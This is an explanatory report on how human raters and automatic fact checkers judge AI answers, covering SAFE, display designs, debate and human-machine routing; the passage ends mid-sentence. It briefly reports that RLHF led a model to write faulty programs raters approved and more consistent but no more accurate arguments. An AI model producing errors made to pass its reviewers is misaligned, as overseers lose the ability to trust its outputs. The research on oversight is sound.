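A single value of m may also mislead. If raters miss 60% of the errors in cautious answers and 90% in emphatic ones, a correction based on the average will still reward sounding emphatic. The developer would need separate estimates for each style, and probably for each subject, which requires more checking. The estimates also go out of date as the model changes. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters approved far more of the faulty programs after RLHF than before, so a correction calculated at the start would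 have been too weak by the end.

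## How do automatic fact checkers work, and can they replace raters?

Having specialists check 2,000 answers to correct the bias in other people's ratings takes a lot of time and money, so developers often use an automatic fact checker instead. This is a program, usually a language model with web search, that gives a verdict on each claim. On short factual claims, these programs can match or beat non-experts at a fraction of the cost. They can't fully replace people, because somebody has to decide how strict a checker should be and find out what it misses.

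### One claim, six steps

To test automatic judges, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long answers, then planted one to three errors in one answer of each pair. One answer, about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, includes the words "The final design included nine stories, including the chamber for the bells". The tower has eight storeys, counting the bell chamber. A typical checker would handle this claim in six steps, and each can go wrong:

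1. **Split the answer.** The checker turns the sentence into atomic claims, such as "The final design included nine storeys". If it separates the number from the words about the bell chamber, a source that counts seven storeys plus a bell chamber will seem to contradict even the correct figure of eight.
2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** "The final design" becomes "the final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa". The same sentence mentions the cathedral next door, and if the checker picks the wrong building, it will check a claim that the model never made.
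3. **Drop what can't be checked.** The answer adds that visitors marvel at the tower's history, which the checker can ignore. If it drops too much, it also loses claims that contain errors.
4. **Search.** The checker looks up how many storeys the tower has. It may find nothing useful, or a page that is out of date or wrong.
5. **Compare the claim with the evidence.** A page about the tower's eight storeys and seven bells contains two numbers, and a careless comparison may use the wrong one.
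6. **Give a verdict.** The right verdict here is "not supported". A common mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as proof that a claim is false.

People also find the third step, deciding which claims are worth checking, difficult. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), pairs of raters with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject judged 958 claims from short texts about science and the humanities. They agreed only modestly on which claims were worth checking (kappa 0.29). Agreement was highest in the physical sciences and mathematics (0.43) and lowest in the arts and humanities (0.17). The search step also had problems, as VeriScore, one of the checkers in the study, sometimes took its evidence from social media.

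### Snippets and whole documents

The best-known checker of this kind is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). DailyAI reports that it ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model that is now long out of date. SAFE splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and drops those that aren't relevant to the question. It then searches Google and reasons about the results.

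SAFE reads the short extracts that a search engine displays, not the pages behind them. These are enough to check how many storeys the tower in the Pisa answer has. But the answer also says that wars with rival cities delayed the tower's completion until 1372. An extract might confirm the date but not the cause of the delay, and SAFE could then accept the whole claim or reject it for lack of evidence. This helps explain why SAFE was right on only 55.9% of claims from research reports.

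Later checkers work more like a person doing research. *SAGE* (2026) describes one that summarises what it has found, identifies what is missing and writes better queries for the next search. DeepFact-Eval, the checker that specialists audited, reads whole documents. This can uncover details that extracts leave out, but it could cost more than a dollar per claim, whereas SAFE could check an entire biography for about 20 cents.

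### SAFE against human raters

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on 16,011 facts from biographies that Min and colleagues' freelancers had checked against Wikipedia. SAFE agreed with the freelancers on 72% of the facts and cost about a twentieth as much. Greyling reports in *Agentic Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) for LLMs* that SAFE was right in 76 of 100 randomly sampled disagreements.

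Suppose that both were right whenever they agreed. Then the 28% of facts on which they disagreed contain all the mistakes:

Human labels that were wrong: 0.28 × 0.76 = 21%

SAFE verdicts that were wrong: 0.28 × 0.24 = 7%

With a sample of 100, the error rates could be anywhere from 19% to 23% for the human raters and from 5% to 9% for SAFE. These figures also assume that the raters and SAFE are right whenever they agree, which understates both rates because the same claim can mislead a person and a program. If one in ten of their shared verdicts was wrong, the error rates would rise to 28% and 14%. The gap would still be about 15 percentage points, since it depends only on the disagreements.

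The result therefore depends on who settled those disagreements, and how. Wei and colleagues settled them themselves, so they were judging their own system. They also used the whole web, as SAFE had, while the freelancers had to rely on Wikipedia. If a claim was true but Wikipedia didn't mention it, a freelancer who followed the instructions would mark it as unsupported. SAFE could find support elsewhere, and Wei and colleagues would count the freelancer's verdict as a mistake.

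Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence on 30 unsupported claims and found support for three. Roughly 40% of the claims in their biographies were unsupported, so if a tenth of those were true, the difference in evidence would explain about 4 of the 21 percentage points. This estimate is rough because 30 claims is a small sample.

The freelancers' agreement with each other is another reason to doubt that they were careless. When two of them checked the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them. If each had made independent mistakes on 21% of the claims, they would have agreed on only about 67%. Both people must therefore have made most of the supposed mistakes. Random slips could not cause that much overlap, but shared instructions and a shared source could, as could errors that are easy to overlook.

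Wei and colleagues called SAFE's performance "superhuman", a word that sparked debate, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The human raters it was compared with could use only one website and, judging by their pay, had less than 40 seconds per claim. SAFE did better than the labels a developer could buy at that price, but the comparison doesn't show how it would have done against a specialist with an hour to spend.

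### Better tools or a better prompt?

Findeis and colleagues' planted errors avoid some of these problems, because the researchers knew which answer they had made worse. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers. The researchers tested GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, with and without a tool that follows most of SAFE's steps. They also tried two prompts. One simply asked for the better answer, while the other gave detailed instructions and had GPT-4o write its own answer first for comparison. These are the shares of pairs for which GPT-4o chose the right answer:

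| Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed | 78% | 80% |

Three non-expert raters chose the right answer 76.8% of the time on average, leaving out the 18% of cases they called a tie. They may well have called ties on the hardest pairs, so leaving those out probably overstates their accuracy. If a tie counts as half a right answer, their score falls to 72%.

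The tools raised accuracy by 18 percentage points with the simple prompt. The detailed prompt alone raised it by 15, and adding the tools to that prompt made almost no difference. For a developer, an easy change to the instructions can therefore help almost as much as a search tool. There were only 100 pairs, so a gap of a few points between GPT-4o and the people could be chance.

GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed when Findeis and colleagues gave it web search and a tool for running code, but no fixed sequence of steps to follow. The model also often ignored the required answer format. Newer models may need less guidance.

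The tools did reduce one bias in a separate test, where the judges chose between a correct program and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Without tools, they chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than chance. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, most of which were versions of GPT-4, may have favoured text that resembled their own. Running the programs raised GPT-4o's accuracy with the detailed prompt from 38% to 72%.

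But raters do more than check facts. Some test questions were dangerous requests, where the better answer was a refusal. The system sometimes checked the facts anyway and chose the more accurate answer over the refusal.

### When people and checkers read the same evidence

Planted errors are artificial, so researchers often compare a checker's verdicts with people's on a model's natural mistakes. To save time, they may show people the search results that the checker collected. If those results are misleading, people and the checker will tend to make the same mistakes, which the researchers will count as agreement.

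To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose search results are misleading for 10% of claims, and the checker gets all of those wrong. On the other 90%, the checker and the rater are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| What the rater reads | Rater's accuracy | Agreement with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the rater found, 80% accurate on every kind of claim | 80% | 63% |
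| The checker's search results | 72% | 71% |

Sharing the evidence makes the rater less accurate and makes the checker look better.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues faced this problem when they compared two checkers with their raters. VeriScore searches the web for evidence, while OpenFActScore in this study checked each claim against a survey article on the topic. The raters had both kinds of evidence but relied mainly on VeriScore's search results.

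| Who judged the claims | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore and the raters | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore and the raters | 61% | 0.05 |

VeriScore agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with each other. Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn that this may be because VeriScore and the raters used the same search results, so VeriScore isn't necessarily the better checker. No raters searched for themselves, so it's unclear how much of the difference between checkers comes from shared evidence. A developer could find out by having some raters look for their own evidence before they see the checker's.

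### How strict should a checker be?

Two checkers can produce very different error rates even with the same evidence. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) examined answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited YouTube videos as sources. Three newer models checked 11,943 claims from those answers against each video's transcript, title, description and upload date. A checker could flag a claim for reasons such as contradicting the video, adding details that weren't in it, or overstating what it said.

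These are the results for general-knowledge questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Checker | Claims flagged | Share of flags for overstatement | Claims flagged for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 60.3% | 7.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 6.2% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 flagged about three times as many claims as the other models. Most of the extra flags were for overstatement, which means exaggerating the scope or certainty of the evidence and so includes overconfident wording. A developer who used GPT-5.2 to score training answers would discourage overconfident wording much more than one who used Gemini.

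Human verdicts didn't settle which checker was right. One person judged 102 claims and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 82% of them. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this person had accepted, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think it applied a stricter standard to borderline overstatements. A second person judged 101 other claims and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94% of them.

The first person may have missed the exaggerations, or noticed them and thought they were harmless. As with the medical answers, someone would have to show that person the checker's objections to find out which.

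Some flags were wrong because the checkers had only transcripts of the videos, so they missed anything that appeared only on screen. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for a sample of about 1,000 claims, half of which it had previously flagged, it flagged about a quarter fewer.

### How laboratories check their graders

AI companies use similar checkers, often called graders, to measure how many false claims their models make. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes one that searches the web for errors in answers to typical ChatGPT requests. Here is what it found:

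| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

To test the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This resembles the SAFE comparison, but OpenAI doesn't say how many disagreements it inspected or how often the grader was right.

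Agreement of 75% is roughly what two people would achieve. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared a small model, GPT-5-nano, with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with the students 76.5% and 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. If all three made mistakes independently and the students were equally accurate, the students would be right about 84% of the time and the model about 89%. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and people and models probably make some of the same mistakes.

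The 75% agreement rate is also a poor guide to how often the grader and people would agree on typical claims. They disagreed on 25% of claims, and each disagreement means one side flagged a claim that the other accepted, so together they flagged at least 25%. That is about twice the error rate the grader found for GPT-4o, so OpenAI probably tested the grader on claims that were more doubtful than usual. If so, agreement on ordinary claims could be much higher, but mostly because both sides would accept nearly all of them.

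Another weakness is that people judged only the claims the grader had extracted. If the grader had skipped the number of storeys in the Pisa answer, nobody would have checked it. To measure such omissions, people would have to read some complete answers and list the claims and errors themselves.

For two public sets of questions, OpenAI used a different grader based on o3. It listed the relevant claims, then checked them in batches of ten and labelled each one true, false or unsure. In its account of this grader, OpenAI doesn't mention comparing it with people. Checking claims in batches saves money but may reduce accuracy, as it did for DeepFact-Eval. Since o3 was also one of the models being graded, the grader might have favoured o3's answers. Such a bias would have helped o3, so it can't explain why GPT-5 with extended reasoning made less than a fifth as many errors as o3.

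A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave people a different role by basing its hallucination test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error, and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. This focuses the test on mistakes that people noticed and cared about, but people often miss errors in confident answers, so the test is less likely to include those. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't describe the grader or any human check of its verdicts.

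Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Astra's hallucination rate in the launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra had the lower rate in every version. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the set-up and the run, a variation about as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate.

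Questions with short, known answers are easier to grade because the grader usually only has to compare the model's answer with a stored one, which avoids most of the six steps. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions of this kind, which it had to answer without looking anything up. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower. But such a test can't measure how many errors a model would make in a page of text about the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

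## What should a checking tool show the rater?

An automatic fact checker can also assist raters instead of replacing them. The checker searches, and the rater sees some or all of its output before giving a verdict. Raw search results may save the rater little work, but a finished verdict may persuade them to repeat the checker's mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's wrong verdict on a claim the rater would have judged better alone, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct verdict.

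Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed raters the output of one checker in nine ways. Quotations from sources helped most. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts made raters much worse at spotting its errors. Once raters had practised, the quotations stopped helping too.

### Which sentences need a person?

The 1,918 sentences in the study came from answers that Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact checkers judged each sentence, and the majority verdict was the reference label. Jain and colleagues built the automatic checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on demonstrations written by people. The checker follows much the same steps as SAFE, but also quotes its sources and explains what the quotations imply for each claim.

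The researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and discarded any output that broke the required format, which left an average of 33 per sentence. The checker's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, 20 verdicts of "accurate" and 13 of "inaccurate" would produce the answer "accurate" with 61% confidence. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

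The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for single unaided crowd workers and 80.6% for their majority vote (84.7% according to the paper's appendix). But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the crowd's majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore used the crowd's verdict on these 280 sentences and the checker's on the other 1,638, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

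The gain comes from about 30 sentences:

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30, and 30 ÷ 1,918 = 1.6 percentage points

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

### Nine displays of one checker's work

The 280 sentences are the ones on which raters most need help, but also the ones on which the checker's conclusions are least trustworthy. Jain and colleagues split a pool of Prolific workers into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different part of the checker's output, with a warning that it could be misleading. These are the results for single raters on the 280 sentences:

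| What the rater saw | All sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

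The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. For unaided accuracy, only 67.3% fits the breakdown in the other two columns, but a caption in the paper gives 69.3%, which would make the gain from quotations four points instead of six.

With the checker's reasoning and verdicts on the screen, raters gained about 15 points when it was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Quotations alone gave a smaller gain of 8 points and no loss, probably because a checker can find useful sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In an example from the paper, the checker examines the claim that strawberries provide a significant part of the recommended vitamin C. It quotes one source for the 40 mg adults need each day and another for the 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries. A rater who sees only the quotations has to compare the numbers, and so may notice if the checker compared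 them badly.

Only the quotations raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). If nine displays had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one doing this well by luck would be about one in five. The improvement on sentences where the checker was right is stronger evidence (p = 0.009).

Groups of raters who saw the checker's confidence score and a label such as "low" still followed its wrong verdicts, even though the score was never much above 60% on these sentences. Raters who saw only the verdict and the score over-relied on them, while the evidence for over-reliance was inconclusive when raters saw the verdict alone.

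Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among raters offered the bonus, those working unaided did somewhat better on sentences the checker had got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

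All nine displays slowed raters down. Raters took the most time when shown only search results, and their accuracy didn't improve, so the checker evidently helped by selecting the quotations.

There is little reason to prefer the full display even for easier sentences, where the checker is usually right. If raters responded to easier sentences as they did to hard ones, the full display would produce more accurate ratings than the quotations once the checker was right about 74% of the time. But from about 76%, the checker alone would be more accurate than a single rater who saw its full output, so a developer would do better to accept its verdict than to pay someone to review it.

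### How much of the gain was practice?

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the quotations on display and took a majority vote. On the 280 sentences, single raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Using these votes instead of the unaided ones raised accuracy on the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%, the study's best result.

However, the 89.3% comes from the first wave of ratings and the 91.3% from a later one, which was open to people who had already taken part. The later wave had no group working without help, so the two-point gain could come from the quotations, from practice or from both. The final wave included groups with and without help, which helps to separate the effect of the quotations from that of practice.

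| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The checker | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Later wave, quotations | 91.3% |
| Final wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Final wave, quotations | 90.5% |
| Final wave, full output with confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters without help closed half of the gap between 89.3% and 91.3%. They might have closed more of it with more votes, since the final wave had only 3.6 ratings per sentence. Individual raters in that wave judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly without help, almost the same as the 75.1% for raters with quotations in the previous wave.

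Practice can't explain the result of the original comparison between displays, because separate groups worked during the same days. Quotations therefore probably help people who are new to the task. In the final wave, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with confidence lowered single raters' accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. More skilled raters make more correct judgements on their own, so wrong verdicts from the tool can overturn more of them.

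Since some of these raters may have remembered the sentences, quotations might stay useful for longer where raters see new claims every day.

### Explanations and source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues had already found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) that explanations mislead people when the model is wrong. They assigned 16 crowd workers to each of five displays, 80 in all, and gave each worker 20 claims. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, now long out of date, ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and had it explain whether the claim was true.

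| What the person saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages, which totaled nearly 1,900 words. A developer who looked only at average accuracy and speed would choose the explanation, even though people who used it were right less than half the time when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

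People who caught a wrong explanation usually did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation said a claim about the burial of Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, was false, then gave details that supported the claim. Looking for contradictions would not have caught a wrong explanation that was consistent, and in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made a model's arguments more consistent without making them more accurate. People also rejected correct explanations, often because of their own memories. One person accepted a false claim about a music room in Alcatraz after recalling a tour of the prison. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have scored higher if they had copied every verdict.

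Showing people explanations both for and against a claim removed most of the over-reliance, but they then did worse on claims where the single explanation would have been right. GPT-3.5 could argue persuasively for a false claim. Given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, it wrote one explanation that confirmed the ranking and another that correctly put him fifth.

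Showing the passages next to the explanation didn't cancel the explanation's influence. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. With 16 people per group, that difference could be due to chance, but the later DeepMind study found the same pattern with larger groups. When the checker was wrong, raters who saw quotations with its reasoning and verdicts did worse than raters who saw quotations without them.

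### Highlights and citations

A display can influence raters without stating a verdict. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat a question with its key facts highlighted in colour, then highlight the same facts wherever the answer used them, so that a reader could trace each step of the answer back to the question. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each, and half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them. The answers came from models since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

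| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |

Highlights made students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose five points on right answers and fell 17 points on wrong ones. Students varied a great deal, so the gain could easily be chance, but the loss is probably real.

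Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But developers usually hire raters to find errors, and in this study the share of errors that participants missed rose from 28% to 45% with highlights. A highlight shows that the answer used a fact from the question, but the rater still has to check whether it used the fact correctly.

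Citations can give the same false reassurance. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared two chatbots' answers. All but one of the 13 models could search the web, and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

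Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), and so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Under the formula reward models use, an answer one unit ahead on the study's scale for either kind of citation has about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently noticed that an answer had sources but rarely noticed whether the sources supported it.

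These are correlations, and longer answers also won more votes, so length or other qualities of answers with citations may explain some of the effect. The voters were ordinary users who chose the answer they preferred, without instructions to check facts. But developers also train models on such preferences, and a model trained on these votes could gain almost as much from adding an irrelevant link as from finding a good source.

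### Critiques

Quotations are useful when a rater already knows which claim to check. In a long answer, the main difficulty is noticing the error, and a model can help by writing a critique to point it out. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). People inserted bugs into programs, and the researchers compared how often contractors and language models caught them. The contractors came from the group that supplied ratings for ChatGPT and typically spent 50 minutes on a task.

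Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version the researchers trained to write critiques, both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors working alone made fewer comments, and some lacked the specialist knowledge a program required. The researchers don't present these contractors as the best possible human reviewers.

A critic that finds more real errors also tends to report more false ones. GPT-4's suggestions to the raters of story summaries involved a similar trade-off, so it matters whether people can reject the false errors. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques are therefore most useful where raters miss many errors, as the medical raters did, and where a second person can check what the critiques flag.

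### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that even a judge who knows less than the models can pick the right answer. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several such experiments, including one by Khan and colleagues from 2024. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That condition makes consultancy look worse than an ordinary assistant would, because ordinary assistants are not told to argue for falsehoods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes this condition and concludes that a debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger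 model's answers more accurately than a consultancy or the answer alone.

Jain and colleagues tested a version of debate that showed raters two full outputs of the checker side by side. It gave the lowest accuracy of their nine displays. The checker had not been trained to argue for a given side, and raters had twice as much text to read as in any other display, so some may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues note that debate has helped when the models had information that the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read, and has done little otherwise. Fact checking on the open web is closer to the second situation, because raters can search the web too, as they could in this study.

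An exchange between the two sides may work better than two fixed statements. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people first recorded whether they believed a claim and how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o, a model that has since been replaced, then argued for three rounds, citing sources, and people could question either copy before giving a final verdict. Comparing the first and final verdicts shows what the debate changed, and the study found that it helped people assess the claims.

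Testing such tools on people is expensive, so researchers often use a weaker model as the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives reason not to assume that the results carry over to people. But in part of that study, the researchers assigned each AI judge a prior belief and told it to rely only on that belief and the arguments. A model playing this role may revise its belief more or less readily than a person would. The finding that debate did not correct weaker models' judgments is also hard to reconcile with the reward-labelling study, in which weak judges benefited, although the tasks were different.

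Developers don't seem to depend on debate yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using methods like debate in production.

### When the machine fills in the answer first

In many rating tasks, a model proposes a label or a number, and a person confirms or corrects it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value attributed to the AI, but the researchers had chosen the values by hand so they knew which were wrong and why.

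How often people caught a wrong value depended mostly on the kind of error:

| Error in the proposed value | Caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen. People could evidently compare a number with a table, but they rarely applied a rule to decide whether it was the right number to report. Gemini's small-boats figure presented the same problem.

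Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected the proposed one. They accepted more of the wrong values than the other half did, but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues took participants' characteristics into account.

Participants' attitudes mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with a low opinion of AI were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong values, though they also rejected more correct ones. People who hadn't taken the survey behaved much like the respondents who were enthusiastic about AI, so a developer who recruits crowd workers in the usual way may get a fairly trusting group.

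A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did starting the task with three wrong values instead of three right ones. Because all participants saw proposed values, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with an empty form.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared people who saw a model's suggestions with people who saw none. The 410 crowd workers labeled quotations from community discussions by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy, with five workers per quotation. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, both since replaced. The crowd's majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed.

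People who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident. They did no worse on simple questions that tested whether they understood the task, so inattention doesn't seem to explain why they adopted so many of the suggested labels. The themes are partly a matter of opinion, and GPT-4's labels may sometimes have been better than the crowd's, so the study doesn't show that the suggestions made people less accurate.

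A model can score higher when a developer tests it against labels from people who saw its suggestions. GPT-4's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though its answers were the same. Agreement between people also rises when they all see the same suggestion, so a developer could not detect the problem from a high score or high agreement.

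### Designing the rater's screen

For raters who are new to a task and judge one claim at a time, the evidence best supports showing a short list of quotations with links to their sources, and no verdict, confidence score or argument. This depends on the tool finding the right passages. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. The quotations should also match the source word for word, which a program can verify. A citation marker that the rater has to click is a poor substitute, because people seem to give an answer credit for having one without opening the source.

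The developer should have a randomly chosen group of raters check the same new claims without the tool. Once that group does as well as the raters who use the tool, the quotations only add time to each claim. None of these tests of displays studied specialists as a separate group, and the same comparison would show whether a display that helps crowd workers also helps specialists.

A developer choosing between displays should test raters on claims with known answers, including some that the tool gets wrong, and compare how often raters catch those errors with and without the tool. Averages alone are not enough, because raters work faster with explanations or highlights but also miss more errors.

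Sometimes raters have to see a tool's verdict because their job is to audit it. It is sensible to ask for their own judgement first, since earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance. This may partly explain why the specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues, who had already judged every claim themselves, resisted most of the checker's mistakes, although their expertise and the pay at stake could also have contributed. Judging first takes time, so it suits doubtful or important claims better than every sentence.

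Rejecting a machine's answer should take no more effort than accepting it. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the machine's answers and another should correct the ones the first group rejects. The extra work is worthwhile mainly when a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, because people who can reject answers freely also reject more correct ones.

Labels for testing a model should come from people who haven't seen that model's suggestions. If a developer can't do this for the whole test, a small sample labelled without the suggestions will show how far they have shifted the other labels. Schroeder and colleagues needed only 200 quotations, with five people labelling each, to find that the suggestions had raised GPT-4's score by 0.32.

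## When should the machine's verdict stand, and when should a person decide?

When an automatic checker and human raters disagree, a developer needs a rule for whose verdict to keep. Routing makes that choice item by item. In the DeepMind study, Rishub Jain and colleagues gave the crowd only the sentences on which the checker was unsure, and this combination did better than either the checker or the crowd alone. Jain has since led two studies of routing on a wider range of tasks, in which the overall gains were tiny or absent.

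### How much could routing gain?

Two quantities decide whether routing can help:

Opportunity = share of items where the person is right and the machine is wrong

Risk = share of items where the person is wrong and the machine is right

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever the person or the machine had it, so its accuracy is the machine's accuracy plus the opportunity, which is the share of items that only the person gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 items from eight datasets that ranged from factual questions to transcripts of possible AI misbehavior. Three raters recruited through Prolific answered each item, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. The machine was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

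| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The machine was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%. A perfect router would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

A perfect router is more accurate than the machine by the opportunity and more accurate than people by the risk, so it beats the better of the two by the smaller of these amounts. The results for three models on 240 questions from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions meant to require web search, show why this matters. The opportunity and risk are calculated from the accuracy figures.

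| Machine | Machine's accuracy | People's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 80.4% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.9% | 80.4% | 73.8% | 1.3% | 81.7% |

People could have corrected nearly three quarters of the small Qwen model's answers, but a developer could get almost all of that benefit by relying on people alone. Routing some decisions to people and others to the model helps most when both are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, as was the case with people and Sonnet.

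A real router is never perfect. Its accuracy is:

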